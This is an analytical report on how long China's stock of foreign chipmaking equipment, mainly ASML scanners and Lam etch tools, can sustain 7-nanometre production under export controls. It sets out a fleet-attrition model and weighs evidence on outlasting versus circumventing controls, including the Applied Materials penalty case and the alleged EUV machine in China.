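YMTC already uses Chinese tools in production. By 2024, equipment from Naura, the etch toolmaker AMEC and the deposition toolmaker Piotech was taking over major production steps, according to TechNode (2024). YMTC still needed key machines from ASML and Lam, and its newest chips made with Chinese equipment had more defects and lower yields. Piotech has since doubled its share of one type of deposition machine on YMTC's lines, from 15 to 30 per cent, according to TrendForce. YMTC would be unlikely to buy more of these machines if yields had stayed poor, although American controls leave it with few alternatives.

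SMIC and CXMT have also suffered significant yield losses from Chinese equipment, supply chain executives told Nikkei Asia, but have continued their trials. An engineer at Naura said that chipmakers give local suppliers the settings and data from their leading foreign machines to help them tune the Chinese ones. Chinese toolmakers will therefore learn faster while the Lam and Tokyo Electron machines still work well.

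Chinese tools can have high market shares without being ready for 7-nanometre chips. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* suggests that the gains in etch and deposition probably come from sales for older processes. Naura, for example, made over 60 per cent of the furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines. Inspection may be China's weakest area after lithography, and a fab that cannot measure its wafers accurately will find it harder to tell whether a new Chinese etch tool is working well.

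### The 50 per cent rule

Since 2025 the Chinese government has required chipmakers to use Chinese-made machines for at least half of the equipment in new capacity. The rule is not public, but three people told Reuters that officials apply it when a chipmaker seeks approval to build or expand a plant, and usually reject applications that fall short. They relax it for advanced lines, for which some Chinese tools do not yet exist.

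A fab can probably comply with the rule without buying any of the new Chinese scanners, although Tom's Hardware argues that the rule guarantees customers for them. Lithography makes up nearly 25 per cent of world spending on chipmaking equipment. If officials measure the required half by value, a fab could import all its scanners and still comply by buying two-thirds of everything else from Chinese companies. The rule mainly pushes fabs towards Chinese etch, deposition and cleaning tools, which are the tools Chinese companies make best.

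The rule covers only new capacity, so it does not require SMIC to replace the foreign machines it already has. It helps the existing lines indirectly, by giving Chinese toolmakers the revenue and experience to improve. One source said officials want plants to eventually use only Chinese equipment.

### Spare parts

To keep an existing Lam etch tool running, a fab needs replacements for the parts that wear out, which are easier to make than a copy of the whole tool. A Chinese supplier can measure the worn part and knows exactly which machine the new part has to fit, and installing it leaves the rest of the fab's process almost unchanged.

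Chinese companies have been working on replacement parts for American machines since the American engineers left. After Lam suspended service in October 2022, YMTC worked with a Beijing toolmaker to replace important parts of Lam's machines, including electrostatic chucks, according to the South China Morning Post. Naura has since developed chucks that replace worn ones in Lam equipment, Reuters' sources said. The chuck is one of the harder etch parts to copy, so Chinese companies can probably make simpler ones, such as edge rings, too. There are no public figures for how long the Chinese chucks last or how they affect yield.

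Chipmakers in China still can't get all the parts they need. Tom's Hardware reports that some foreign tools SMIC bought now stand idle because sanctioned suppliers no longer provide parts and service on normal terms. Two local component makers, Gopptix and Fortune Precision, have been expanding their plants next to SMIC's in Beijing, which suggests demand is strong.

Scanner parts are harder to replace, and there is little evidence that ASML machines use Chinese-made ones. The stages, optics and sensors that independent engineers have fitted to older scanners were mostly second-hand foreign parts. Peter Wennink has said that ASML can service most of its scanners in China, but not with American spare parts that fall under export controls. This gives Chinese fabs a reason to look for substitutes even without a servicing ban.

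The laser chamber would be the most useful scanner part for a Chinese company to copy. Busy fabs replace it regularly but in small numbers. RSLaser could also replace a scanner's whole laser with one of its own. A laser that fires 4,000 pulses a second instead of 6,000 would slow the scanner down, but a government with spare scanners could accept that. Unstable light would be a more serious problem on the finest layers.

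Chinese-made lenses matter greatly for building new scanners but much less for the existing fleet, whose Zeiss lenses wear slowly. Investment in them so far looks modest. In 2023 a Huawei-backed fund paid about $15 million for a 37 per cent stake in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which is trying to make such lenses. By comparison, the Zeiss subsidiary that supplies ASML had revenue of €4.1 billion in 2024.

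State-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan in total, or an average of about 2 million yuan ($290,000) each. SMEE charged about 110 million yuan for a single dry scanner in a government contract that December, so nearly all the orders must have been for parts or minor equipment.

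## How long will the stock last?

If ASML continues to service its machines in China, Chinese fabs will probably still be able to make 7-nanometre chips on them in the 2040s. If ASML left but parts and experienced engineers were still available, enough scanners would keep working until about 2043 in a simple model, or only until 2031 if advanced fabs could not take scanners from other fabs. If the supply of parts ended too, the number of working scanners would fall below what 7-nanometre production needs sometime between 2029 and 2031. Nobody has measured how fast unsupported scanners fail, so these dates depend on assumed loss rates.

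### Four clocks

People who ask how long the stock will last may be asking about four different periods, which end at different times.

| Clock | What it measures | Best available figure |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | How long fabs can add new lines with foreign machines they have bought but not installed | Three years for CXMT and YMTC, from one source |
| Parts | How long stored spare parts can maintain the machines | None published |
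| Running | How long the installed machines can still print chips | Up to 30 years with servicing; estimates without it start at about a year |
| Value | How long the chips are worth making | Differs for AI chips and memory |

The three-year purchases by CXMT and YMTC indicate only how long the two companies could keep expanding. The Russian article *Китайские производители памяти CXMT и YMTC закупили у ASML литографы* (2026) explains that the machines would let them do so without waiting for Chinese scanners if export rules tightened.

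How long the stock can support expansion also depends on how fast the companies grow. Morgan Stanley expects CXMT to reach 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). That is about 150,000 more than Tom's Hardware expects at the end of 2026. If each wafer needs 20 immersion exposure passes, an illustrative number, the extra wafers would take about 30 scanners, at a cautious 1.2 million passes a year each. A company that planned for that growth but expanded to 600,000 wafers a month would use up its reserve well before 2028.

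YMTC's reserve should last longer, because the same lithography tools can make NAND chips with 128, 232 or more than 300 layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold*.

Estimates of capacity can also be mistaken for estimates of duration. Another Russian article, *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026), summarises the CTS report and says in its headline that the 343 scanners will last several years. This is based on the CTS estimate that one NXT:1980i could support production of more than 100,000 chips a year in the class of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Each 910C contains two dies, so eight scanners could meet Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million dies. The CTS estimate is a yearly rate, so it does not show how many years the scanners will work. Making chips does not use up a scanner as long as somebody replaces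 the parts that wear out.

How long a store of parts lasts depends on how many machines share it. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese fabs had 100 spare laser chambers. If the whole scanner fleet ran hard, it would use them up in four to six months. If the fabs saved them for 27 scanners, enough for 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month on the most cautious estimate, the chambers would last about five or six years.

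Repairs and expansion also draw on the same stored machines. A fab can install a crated scanner on a new line or use it for parts to repair an old line, but not both.

### How long the chips stay worth making

China's stock of equipment loses value fastest for making AI chips. McGuire calculated from Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans that Huawei's best chip would go from having about a fifth of the processing power of Nvidia's best to 4 per cent by the end of 2027. A Chinese buyer would then need 25 Huawei chips instead of five to match one Nvidia chip, plus the extra electricity and networking to run them.

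But the comparison with the American chip matters only if Chinese companies can buy that chip. IO+ notes that Washington has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Over the next few years, large sales of this kind would shorten the useful life of SMIC's 7-nanometre lines more than worn scanners would. If Washington stopped the sales, even a much weaker domestic chip would stay valuable.

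Memory chipmakers have more time. CXMT made a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, without any EUV machines. The company says its newest process gets at least 50 per cent more dies from each wafer than the last, so its old scanners are still producing better chips. Part of that profit comes from a shortage that will eventually end. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies told The Korea Times that she expects the Chinese and foreign memory markets to diverge. If they do, CXMT would still have customers in China after its chips fell behind.

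### Earlier predictions and what happened

The dates given in some forecasts have already passed. In April 2024, American officials were pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing machines in China. PC Gamer's *The US seeks not just to block China's access* quoted Paul Triolo, a senior associate at CSIS, who expected a servicing cut-off to "inexorably degrade" the equipment even as its owners tried to keep it running.

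In August 2024 Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that the equipment could fail much sooner. It cited a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government would let some of ASML's servicing licences expire at the end of the year. The article said that without maintenance and spare parts, SMIC's more advanced scanners might be inoperable by 2025, and the company might lose its 7- and 5-nanometre production.

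SMIC was still making 7-nanometre chips in 2025 and introduced its N+3 process late that year. This does not show that scanners can run without ASML, because ASML never withdrew. McGuire and CNAS both described allied servicing as continuing in late 2025. The 2024 article was wrong about Dutch policy. Its claim about the machines remains untested, as do Triolo's forecast and the CNAS prediction that the fleet would degrade significantly within a year.

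ASML has already been unable to fit controlled American parts to some of its machines in China. In April 2024 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that this affected only a limited number of systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. SMIC's continued production suggests that ASML could work around the missing American parts, but it is weak evidence of how Chinese chipmakers would cope with the much larger loss of ASML's own engineers, software and parts.

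McGuire also told Congress that China might be able to maintain its 7-nanometre production for the foreseeable future if allies did not restrict servicing. This is the only forecast whose condition has held. Allies have not restricted servicing, and a year later the production continues.

### A model of the fleet

A model with five inputs can turn these rival forecasts into dates. It counts scanners that are still accurate enough for advanced layers, not all those that can still print something:

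N(t+1) = N(t) − d × (1 − r) × N(t) + a

N(t) is the number of working foreign scanners in China after t years. Each year a share d of them fails or drifts out of tolerance, engineers repair a share r of those using parts from the rest, and the number of new scanners that arrive is a. Advanced lines run short of scanners when N(t) drops below M, the number they need.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
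| Scanners at the end of 2027 | 340 | Estimate, from the low end of the range for December 2026 |
| M, for 7-nanometre logic only | 27 | Most cautious estimate for 50,000 wafers a month |
| M, for logic and CXMT's DRAM | 100 | 27 plus about 70 for 350,000 DRAM wafers a month, assuming 20 exposures each and 1.2 million passes per scanner a year |
| d, yearly loss | 1 to 75 per cent | Assumed, with some evidence at both ends |
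| r, recovered by salvage | One-quarter or none | Assumed |
| a, new scanners each year | None | Assumed; the effect of new Chinese scanners comes later |

The model starts at the end of 2027 because the House version of the MATCH Act would give allies until about October of that year to match American rules. It also assumes that China could move scanners from any fab to the advanced lines, which is generous. With no new scanners arriving, the time until the fleet falls below M is:

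t = ln(N(0) ÷ M) ÷ −ln(1 − d × (1 − r))

ASML's record gives a starting point for estimating how quickly serviced machines are lost. According to Powers, more than 5,000 ASML systems were still in use at the end of 2022, about 95 per cent of those sold in the previous 30 years. Customers had therefore retired about 260. If we assume the average machine had been in service for 10 to 15 years, the loss was 0.3 to 0.5 per cent a year. The model uses higher rates of 1 and 3 per cent because a machine still in use may not be accurate enough for 7-nanometre layers.

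The laser chamber is the best guide to how long the stock would last under a complete cut-off. Chambers have a published life of 15 to 20 months, so 60 to 80 per cent of the lasers in a busy fleet would need a new one within a year. The model uses 75 per cent, and a lower estimate of 50 per cent in case fabs had some chambers in stock or could run them past their recommended lives.

There is no comparable evidence for the middle case, where ASML leaves but parts and local engineers remain. The rates of 10 and 20 per cent are assumptions that the average scanner would stay accurate enough to use for ten and five years, respectively.

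| Case | Yearly loss (assumed) | Recovered by salvage (assumed) | Below 100 scanners | Below 27 scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied servicing continues | 1% | none | after 2060 | after 2060 |
| | 3% | none | after 2060 | after 2060 |
| Servicing ends, parts and local engineers remain | 10% | one-quarter | 2043 | 2060 |
| | 20% | one-quarter | 2035 | 2043 |
| Servicing and parts both end | 50% | none | 2029 | 2031 |
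| | 75% | none | 2028 | 2029 |

### If servicing continues

The dates after 2060 mean only that old age would limit production before random losses did. If CNAS is right that a serviced scanner can last up to 30 years, the 179 machines from 2024 and 2025 would reach that age in the mid-2050s. They might become too inaccurate for 7-nanometre layers much earlier.

China's stock of foreign chipmaking equipment would very probably outlast the period when China needs it most, because the most detailed forecast is that Chinese scanners capable of 7-nanometre production will arrive in the mid-2030s.

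### If ASML leaves but parts remain

This case is closest to what Chinese fabs are preparing for. Tom's Hardware reported that they were already using outside engineers and grey-market parts on older ASML scanners in case of a servicing ban. At the model's 20 per cent loss rate, China could supply advanced logic and CXMT's memory until 2035, about when Chinese-made scanners might take over.

Salvage is the least certain part of this case. Engineers can take a working stage or sensor from a scanner whose lens has failed, but dismantling the machine takes skill. In October 2025, TrendForce relayed an unconfirmed report that Chinese engineers had damaged an older ASML system while taking it apart. The assumed one-quarter allows for several donor machines per successful repair.

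The stock would run short sooner if the finest layers needed ASML's newest models, since China has only 28 of them. Nine could do the finest exposures on about 32,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres. If China lost 20 per cent of the 28 scanners each year, with the same salvage, fewer than nine would remain by the end of 2034. SMIC could delay this by using its NXT:1980i machines for more of the hard layers, with some loss of yield or speed.

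### If parts run out too

In a complete cut-off, the CNAS prediction of significant degradation within a year would be correct. The fleet would fall from 340 scanners to between 85 and 170 by the end of 2028. Yet 7-nanometre production could continue for another one to three years because it needs so few scanners. Huawei's chips could therefore still be on sale while China's scanners were failing.

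The model leaves out salvage here because most of the scanners would fail when their laser chambers wore out, leaving no good chambers to reuse. But a government could shut down some scanners early and use their chambers in the others. If it kept 27 running and stopped the other 313, the idle scanners would hold the equivalent of about 156 new chambers, assuming the average chamber was half used. The working scanners would need 16 to 22 chambers a year, so the supply would last seven to ten years.

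That is an upper limit. Chambers from Cymer and Gigaphoton lasers may not be interchangeable, other parts would fail in the meantime, and nearly all of China's memory and 28-nanometre production would stop. A government would do this only in an emergency. But the possibility makes the worst dates less certain, because a country prepared to give up most of its other chips could keep a small 7-nanometre line supplied into the 2030s.

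### Etch tools run short sooner

Etch tools need a different calculation because they use up parts every few weeks. What matters is the size of the store and how much of the demand other suppliers can meet:

T = S ÷ (1 − s)

S is the number of months the stored parts would last at the normal rate of use. The share of parts that comes from elsewhere, such as Chinese factories or the second-hand market, is s, and T is the number of months until the stored parts run out. No public figure exists for S, so the table uses two assumed values. The dates are again counted from the end of 2027.

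| Stored parts (assumed) | No other supply | Half from elsewhere | 90% from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | mid-2028 | end of 2028 | end of 2032 |
| 12 months | end of 2028 | end of 2029 | end of 2037 |

With no other supply, a six-month store of etch parts would run out before the number of working scanners fell below 100, the higher figure for how many are needed. Etch tools would therefore fail first in a complete cut-off, unless fabs had stored more than about a year of parts.

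SMIC's experience with Lam's machines makes that outcome unlikely. Lam stopped official support in October 2022, about 50 months ago. If SMIC still runs its Lam chambers at the old rate, S ÷ (1 − s) must be at least 50. With a six-month store, at least 88 per cent of the parts would have to come from elsewhere, and with a two-year store, at least 52 per cent. So SMIC either had a very large store or found other sources for most of the parts it used. It may also have replaced some of the chambers with Tokyo Electron or Chinese ones, which would lower both percentages.

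The MATCH Act would also leave fabs dependent on stored parts for Tokyo Electron's etch tools, and Chinese factories may need time to copy those parts. A fab that ran out of stored parts would still produce some chips. If other suppliers covered 80 per cent of the parts, the fab could run about 80 per cent of its chambers, probably with worse yields.

Fabs can also replace a whole foreign tool with a Chinese one. Naura already supplies etch tools for NAND with more than 300 layers, according to Tom's Hardware, so YMTC has a local alternative for its hardest step. SMIC is still testing Naura's tools at 7 nanometres. ASML's scanners have no comparable local alternative. Etch tools would probably cause trouble first, but how long advanced production lasted would depend on the scanners, unless the other sources also ran out.

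### Which assumption matters most

The table's base case assumes that ASML leaves, parts remain available and 20 per cent of scanners are lost each year. In the model, the number of working scanners then falls below 27 after 15.6 years. Each row changes only one input.

| Input | Pessimistic value | Years | Optimistic value | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss | 50% | 5.4 | 10% | 32.5 |
| Scanners available to advanced lines | 50 | 3.8 | 400 | 16.6 |
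| Scanners needed | 100 | 7.5 | 9 | 22.3 |
| Failed scanners recovered | none | 11.4 | half | 24.0 |
| New scanners each year | none | 15.6 | 5 | never below 27 |

Of all the inputs, the loss rate affects the estimate most and has the least evidence behind it. Varying it from 10 to 50 per cent changes how long the stock lasts by 27 years. Observing a large immersion fleet run for a year without ASML's support would improve the estimate more than a perfect count of China's scanners.

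The next factor is how many scanners advanced fabs can use. The size of SMIC's fleet is not public, so 50 is an assumption. If SMIC had only those 50 and could get no others, it would fall below 27 scanners in 2031 even with parts available. Memory makers are the obvious source of more, but they are making record profits with their machines, and Beijing would have to force them to give any up. If CXMT instead grew to 500,000 wafers a month, the combined need would rise from 100 scanners to about 127, and the stock would fall below it in 2034 rather than 2035.

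The exact size of the national fleet matters much less. Sixty extra scanners add only one year, because a larger fleet also loses more machines each year. The 179 scanners that Chinese fabs bought in 2024 and 2025 roughly doubled the fleet. That added about four and a half years if parts are available and the loss is 20 per cent, but only one year in a complete cut-off with a 50 per cent loss. Stockpiling scanners without parts therefore protects well against a ban on sales alone but poorly against a ban on servicing.

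New Chinese scanners could change the answer after a few years. Adding five a year, each doing the work of one ASML machine, would keep the fleet at about 33, above the 27 needed. If each Chinese scanner did half as much work, China would need ten a year, half of what Aishengna reportedly plans to build in 2027. The scanners could have this effect even before they can print 7-nanometre layers, by taking over easier work and freeing ASML machines for those layers.

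This would not be enough in a complete cut-off. Replacing half of 27 scanners would take about 14 ASML-class machines a year, or 27 Chinese machines with half the output each. The Chinese scanners depend on Zeiss lenses and some Japanese components, so a cut-off strict enough to stop repairs of ASML's machines could also slow the supply of their replacements.

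## What evidence would show that controls are being outlasted and not circumvented?

Most of what outsiders can observe about Chinese chipmaking fits more than one explanation. Steady 7-nanometre output, for example, could come from old machines, permitted imports, smuggled tools or Chinese replacements. The most useful evidence would be records of spare parts and servicing, or a chip with features that no known machine in China could have printed. In the clearest documented breach, Applied Materials sent 54 ion implanters to SMIC through South Korea without licences. But the scanners that Chinese fabs imported openly, and that ASML still services, are more than enough to explain China's current output of advanced chips.

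### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should appear in the data if a single explanation accounted for most of the output.

| Observation | Outlasting | Permitted purchase | Circumvention | Substitution | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool imports | Jump before a control, then fall | Continue for types still allowed | Look like permitted purchases, or don't appear at all | Fall while Chinese toolmakers' sales rise | Partly |
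| Parts imports | Jump early, then fall | Continue | Rise at firms with too few machines to need them | Fall, except for components that Chinese toolmakers need | Yes |
| Toolmakers' service revenue | Low if fabs do their own upkeep | Grows with the number of machines | Low, though the machines keep running | Falls as foreign machines retire | Partly |
| Fab capacity | Flat, or grows as fabs unpack stored machines | Grows | Grows | Grows | No, fits all four |
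| Yields | Drift down as machines wear | Steady or rising | Steady or rising | Dip when new tools arrive, then recover | No, too many other causes |
| Teardown results | Features that known machines can print | The same | Perhaps features that known machines cannot print | The same as outlasting, for now | Only in the extreme case |
| Tender records | Orders for parts, repairs and moving machines | Awards to foreign brands | Few records, or buyers that have no fab | Awards to Chinese firms | Shows substitution only |

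Falling tool imports are weaker evidence of outlasting than they seem. China's share of ASML's system sales has shrunk since 2024, as expected if Chinese fabs rushed to buy tools and are now relying on that stock. But it would also shrink if the fabs were switching to local tools or had bought more than they could install.

Service revenue shows whether a fab still has its toolmaker's help. If ASML's service income from China collapsed while chip output held up, the fabs would have to be using stored, Chinese or smuggled parts, and only detailed data on parts could show which.

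Yields settle little, as SMIC's problems in 2025 showed, because poor maintenance and hastily shipped machines could each have caused them.

### The balance-sheet test

An analyst can look for hidden machines by multiplying the number of known scanners by the exposures each can make in a year, then comparing the result with the exposures needed for the observed output. If the output needs more exposures than the known scanners can make, either the estimates are wrong or some scanners are missing from the count.

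SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026. This is a high estimate. With 54 immersion exposures per wafer and 1.5 million exposures per scanner a year, the calculation is:

60,000 × 12 × 54 ÷ 1,500,000 = 26 scanners

The SemiWiki analysis credits SMIC with at least nine of ASML's newer immersion scanners. SMIC's other 17 are probably among the 270 or so NXT:1980i scanners that Chinese fabs imported openly. Customs officers recorded those imports, but the public doesn't know which fab has which machine, so someone who knew only about the nine would conclude that the other 17 were unrecorded.

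The result therefore depends on which scanners the analyst assumes SMIC could use.

| Scanners available for 7-nanometre wafers | Most they could make, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| SMIC's nine newer models | 21,000 |
| Those nine plus 10 spare scanners (low end of Bernstein's estimates) | 44,000 |
| Those nine plus 60 spare scanners (high end) | 160,000 |
| All 343 in the national count | 794,000 |

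Nikkei's sources put China's actual output in February 2026 below 20,000 wafers a month, which the nine newer scanners could just about produce on their own. Even SemiAnalysis's figure of 60,000 is well within what the fleet could produce if Bernstein's higher estimate of spare capacity is right.

The last row shows how slack weakens the test. If a front company had secretly brought 20 more scanners into China, SMIC's output could still be what it is today, and the balance sheet would not show the extra machines. A large lawful fleet also reduces the motive to smuggle scanners, but that isn't evidence that nobody did.

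The estimates also have wide margins of error. With the most favourable assumptions (34 exposures per wafer and 2.2 million per scanner), the same machines could make 2.3 times as many wafers as the table shows. Only output above that level could clearly indicate hidden machines.

Starting from finished chips instead of wafers leads to the same conclusion. The highest estimate of Huawei's production in 2025 was 800,000 Ascend 910C processors, each with two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. About 80 such dies fit on a wafer, and 39 per cent would work at the defect density SemiAnalysis gives for SMIC. Making the 1.6 million working dies would take about 51,000 wafers, enough to occupy two scanners full-time.

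However, most of those dies came from Huawei's stock of TSMC wafers, not from SMIC, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). Epoch AI expects Huawei's newer Ascend 950 to depend much more on SMIC, so counts of Huawei's chips should become a better guide to SMIC's production.

### Where the test works better

The balance sheet is most useful for equipment that China has little of. No EUV scanner is lawfully in China, so a single chip made there with an EUV-printed layer would show that China had either a smuggled ASML scanner or one of its own. Such a layer might be recognisable by 40-nanometre wiring that turns corners, which quadruple patterning does not produce. TechInsights concluded from its teardown of the Kirin 9030 that SMIC made the chip with DUV.

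The method could also work for spare parts, because fabs use them up. A fab buys a scanner once, but it has to keep buying electrodes for an etch chamber that needs four to nine new ones a year. An unlisted fab that orders parts for 100 chambers but has only 40 is probably supplying another fab. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron could check for this in their own sales records, but outsiders can't because the companies do not publish parts sales by customer.

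If Chinese fabs were outlasting the controls, a servicing ban would cause their machines to drift slowly, and chips of the same design might vary more in line width each year. Machines that received smuggled parts would drift much less. The difference could take years to appear, because a fab can first move its worn scanners to easier layers.

ASML's engineers work inside Chinese fabs and would probably notice a scanner that had moved from a 28-nanometre plant to SMIC South, at the latest when its new owner asked for a repair. A ban that forced them to leave would also remove some of the best evidence of such moves, because ASML's knowledge of where the machines are would soon be out of date.

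### The Applied Materials case

Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million to settle charges that it had illegally exported equipment to SMIC. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) called it the second-highest penalty the Bureau had ever imposed. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum.

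The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes a case involving ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The order is unusually detailed because investigators had the company's internal emails.

- Spring 2020: Applied expected restrictions on customers such as SMIC and began planning a "dual-build" process. Its factory in Gloucester, Massachusetts, would partly build the implanters and ship them with the remaining parts to a subsidiary in South Korea. The subsidiary would finish and test them, then send them to SMIC.
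- 25 September 2020: The Bureau told Applied that it needed a licence to send certain items to SMIC. The next day a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea.
- December 2020: The United States put SMIC on the Entity List, so Applied needed a licence for anything under US jurisdiction.
- March 2021 to June 2022: Applied sent SMIC the main equipment for 54 implanters through South Korea, worth about $118 million. The Bureau also charged it with two attempted shipments, one before this period and one after it.

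At the same time, Applied was seeking licences to ship implanters directly from Massachusetts. According to the order, it sped up the Korean route because it feared losing business to foreign competitors if the licences were late or refused.

Goods that originate in the United States remain under US jurisdiction wherever they go, so the machines finished in South Korea still needed a licence. But Applied's suppliers made the outer enclosures and wafer-loading units in Asia and shipped them from Singapore, and these parts needed no licence. Some parts of the same implanter therefore reached SMIC lawfully while others did not.

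The order is much stronger evidence of circumvention than the general warnings from CNAS and McGuire, because it names six SMIC subsidiaries that received implanters after the listing. One of them, SMIC South, runs the 7-nanometre process, so some of China's 7-nanometre wafers have probably passed through a machine that reached SMIC in breach of US controls.

The 54 implanters are a significant but not overwhelming number. SMIC bought 180 tools of all kinds from Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020, for about $1.4 billion. The implanters were spread over several fabs, most of which make older chips, and SMIC might have managed without them by moving implanters from its other plants or buying from another seller.

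The order also contains evidence of the other explanations. Many of the 180 tools are still running, which counts as outlasting the controls. Applied kept selling to SMIC affiliates that were not on the Entity List, and the Bureau did not charge it for those sales, so they would be permitted purchases.

The last charged act was in July 2022, and the settlement came more than three and a half years later. If a toolmaker did the same thing in 2025, the public might not learn about it until 2029, so the small number of known cases from recent years is weak evidence that few violations occurred. The case may also have made toolmakers more careful, since the employees and executives responsible have left Applied and the company must audit its export compliance. Freifeld and Ward reported for Reuters that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their related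 investigations.

### Affiliates and neighbouring fabs

A listed company can get equipment through a related company that is not on the list. McGuire gave Congress several examples in November 2025. Some of Huawei's unlisted fabs stand across the street from listed ones, including SwaySure. SMIC describes its newer plants in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin as 28-nanometre sites, but McGuire says evidence suggests they are working well below that. He calls GTX Semiconductor a "cut out" that its founders created to get around restrictions on ICRD, a listed Shanghai research centre.

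McGuire's list names the companies but does not show where any particular machine went. Buying a tool for an unlisted fab is usually lawful, even if the fab's owner has a listed sister company. A breach occurs only if the tool later goes to a different user or is put to a different use without a licence.

The CTS report, as summarised by Lianhe Zaobao, describes three ways in which a fab's scanner could end up making advanced chips:

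- The fab upgrades its own production line.
- It sends the whole machine, or important parts of it, to a restricted fab.
- It exposes half-finished wafers for the restricted fab and sends them back.

Sending wafers back and forth between fabs would be the hardest to detect, because the scanner never moves, its owner can show inspectors a lawful purchase, and the finished chip looks the same as any other. Two fabs on the same street could do it easily. The CTS report presents these as risks, not documented cases.

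The House Select Committee on the CCP has better data on sales, but not on diversion. It found that Lam may have redirected some sales from listed companies to newer ones not yet listed. The Committee chose not to investigate illegal conduct, so its findings cannot show circumvention. They do show that when the United States lists companies one at a time, substitutes can buy lawfully until they are listed too.

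Shortly before the Committee published its report in October 2025, the Bureau announced a rule that extended restrictions to any company at least half-owned by a listed one. The Committee pointed out that Chinese companies can cooperate without official corporate links, and the rule would not reach SwaySure through Huawei because Huawei does not formally own it.

Claims of circumvention also have a legal use, which is a reason to read them carefully. McGuire proposed that the Bureau officially conclude that advanced Chinese fabs have probably acquired equipment in breach of the controls. US law restricts dealings with goods involved in a violation, so the Bureau could then require a licence from any company that services machines in those fabs, including ASML. CNAS makes the same argument and calls the legal basis clear. Neither cites a specific purchase as evidence. The Applied order, published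 a few months later, supports the claim for SMIC but not for the other advanced fabs.

### Machines from Southeast Asia

China's fast-growing imports of chipmaking equipment from Singapore and Malaysia can look like evasion of American controls. A Nikkei Asia analysis of Chinese customs data, republished by KrASIA, found that imports from Singapore rose by more than 17 per cent in 2025 to $5.7 billion. Those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion, while direct imports from the United States fell by more than a third to about $2 billion.

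Most of the growth has an ordinary explanation. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that American toolmakers have been expanding their factories in the region. Lam is building a large operation in Malaysia, and Applied and KLA manufacture in Singapore. Shipping American-branded machines from these factories to an unlisted fab can be legal.

Until December 2024, even some sales to listed fabs were legal by this route. McGuire told Congress that the Biden administration had discovered overseas subsidiaries of American and allied companies selling certain equipment to listed fabs without a licence, which their parent companies could not do. The foreign direct product rule closed this loophole for Singapore and Malaysia, which were not exempt. American toolmakers' sales to restricted fabs slowed in the following three months, which suggests that some of the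 earlier sales had depended on the loophole.

Those sales were permitted when they took place. A month later, the same shipment to the same fab would have been circumvention unless the seller had a licence. The customs record would be the same in both cases, because it lists the country of origin and the value but not the licence.

Customs data would not have exposed the Applied case either, because SMIC's implanters arrived from South Korea and Singapore, which both legally export large amounts of chipmaking equipment.

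### The alleged EUV machine

In meetings that began in April 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that Washington believed one of the company's EUV machines could be operating in China. Bloomberg reported the meetings in June, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). If the claim were true, it would be the most serious known failure of the controls.

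According to Asia Times, US officials said they had information that ASML had exported equipment associated with EUV systems, including special equipment for transporting them, but declined to disclose the evidence because it was sensitive. IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026) also noted that Washington had presented no public evidence for its suspicion.

ASML denied it and gave reasons that outsiders can partly check. In a document it circulated in Washington, ASML said that 314 of its EUV machines were operating worldwide and another 26 were decommissioned, none of them in China. The company can detect when a machine loses its connection, and says customers cannot move one without its help. The most advanced models weigh 180 tonnes, and all the machines need regular maintenance by ASML staff.

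This kind of monitoring works for machines in use. For the 26 decommissioned machines, ASML presumably relies on its records of where they went. An independent inspection of them would be the most direct check, and it should be feasible because there are so few.

The two sides' statements may not contradict each other. Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China* quotes ASML as denying that it ever shipped a machine, or any component or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". A transport frame might not count as equipment used in the machine. The denial also covers only ASML's own shipments, not what a reseller might have done with used parts.

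Imported parts for China's own EUV prototype could also have led US officials to suspect that China had a complete ASML system. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built the prototype in Shenzhen, and that it was running but had not yet made working chips. A columnist quoted by Asia Times suggested more simply that officials had confused a DUV machine with an EUV one.

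The public evidence for the allegation is therefore weak, although the officials may have better evidence that they cannot publish. The allegation also does not help explain current chip production, since SMIC did not need EUV to make the Kirin 9030.

### How far the data can be trusted

Customs data are good for national totals but much worse for counting machines. The Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (2024), for instance, found that China was the world's largest importer of chipmaking equipment in 2023. But the international customs heading for this equipment, 8486, covers both machines and their parts. Its subheadings separate the two, but published totals often don't, and pumps and other general-purpose parts enter under different headings. A dismantled second-hand scanner could arrive as several shipments of parts.

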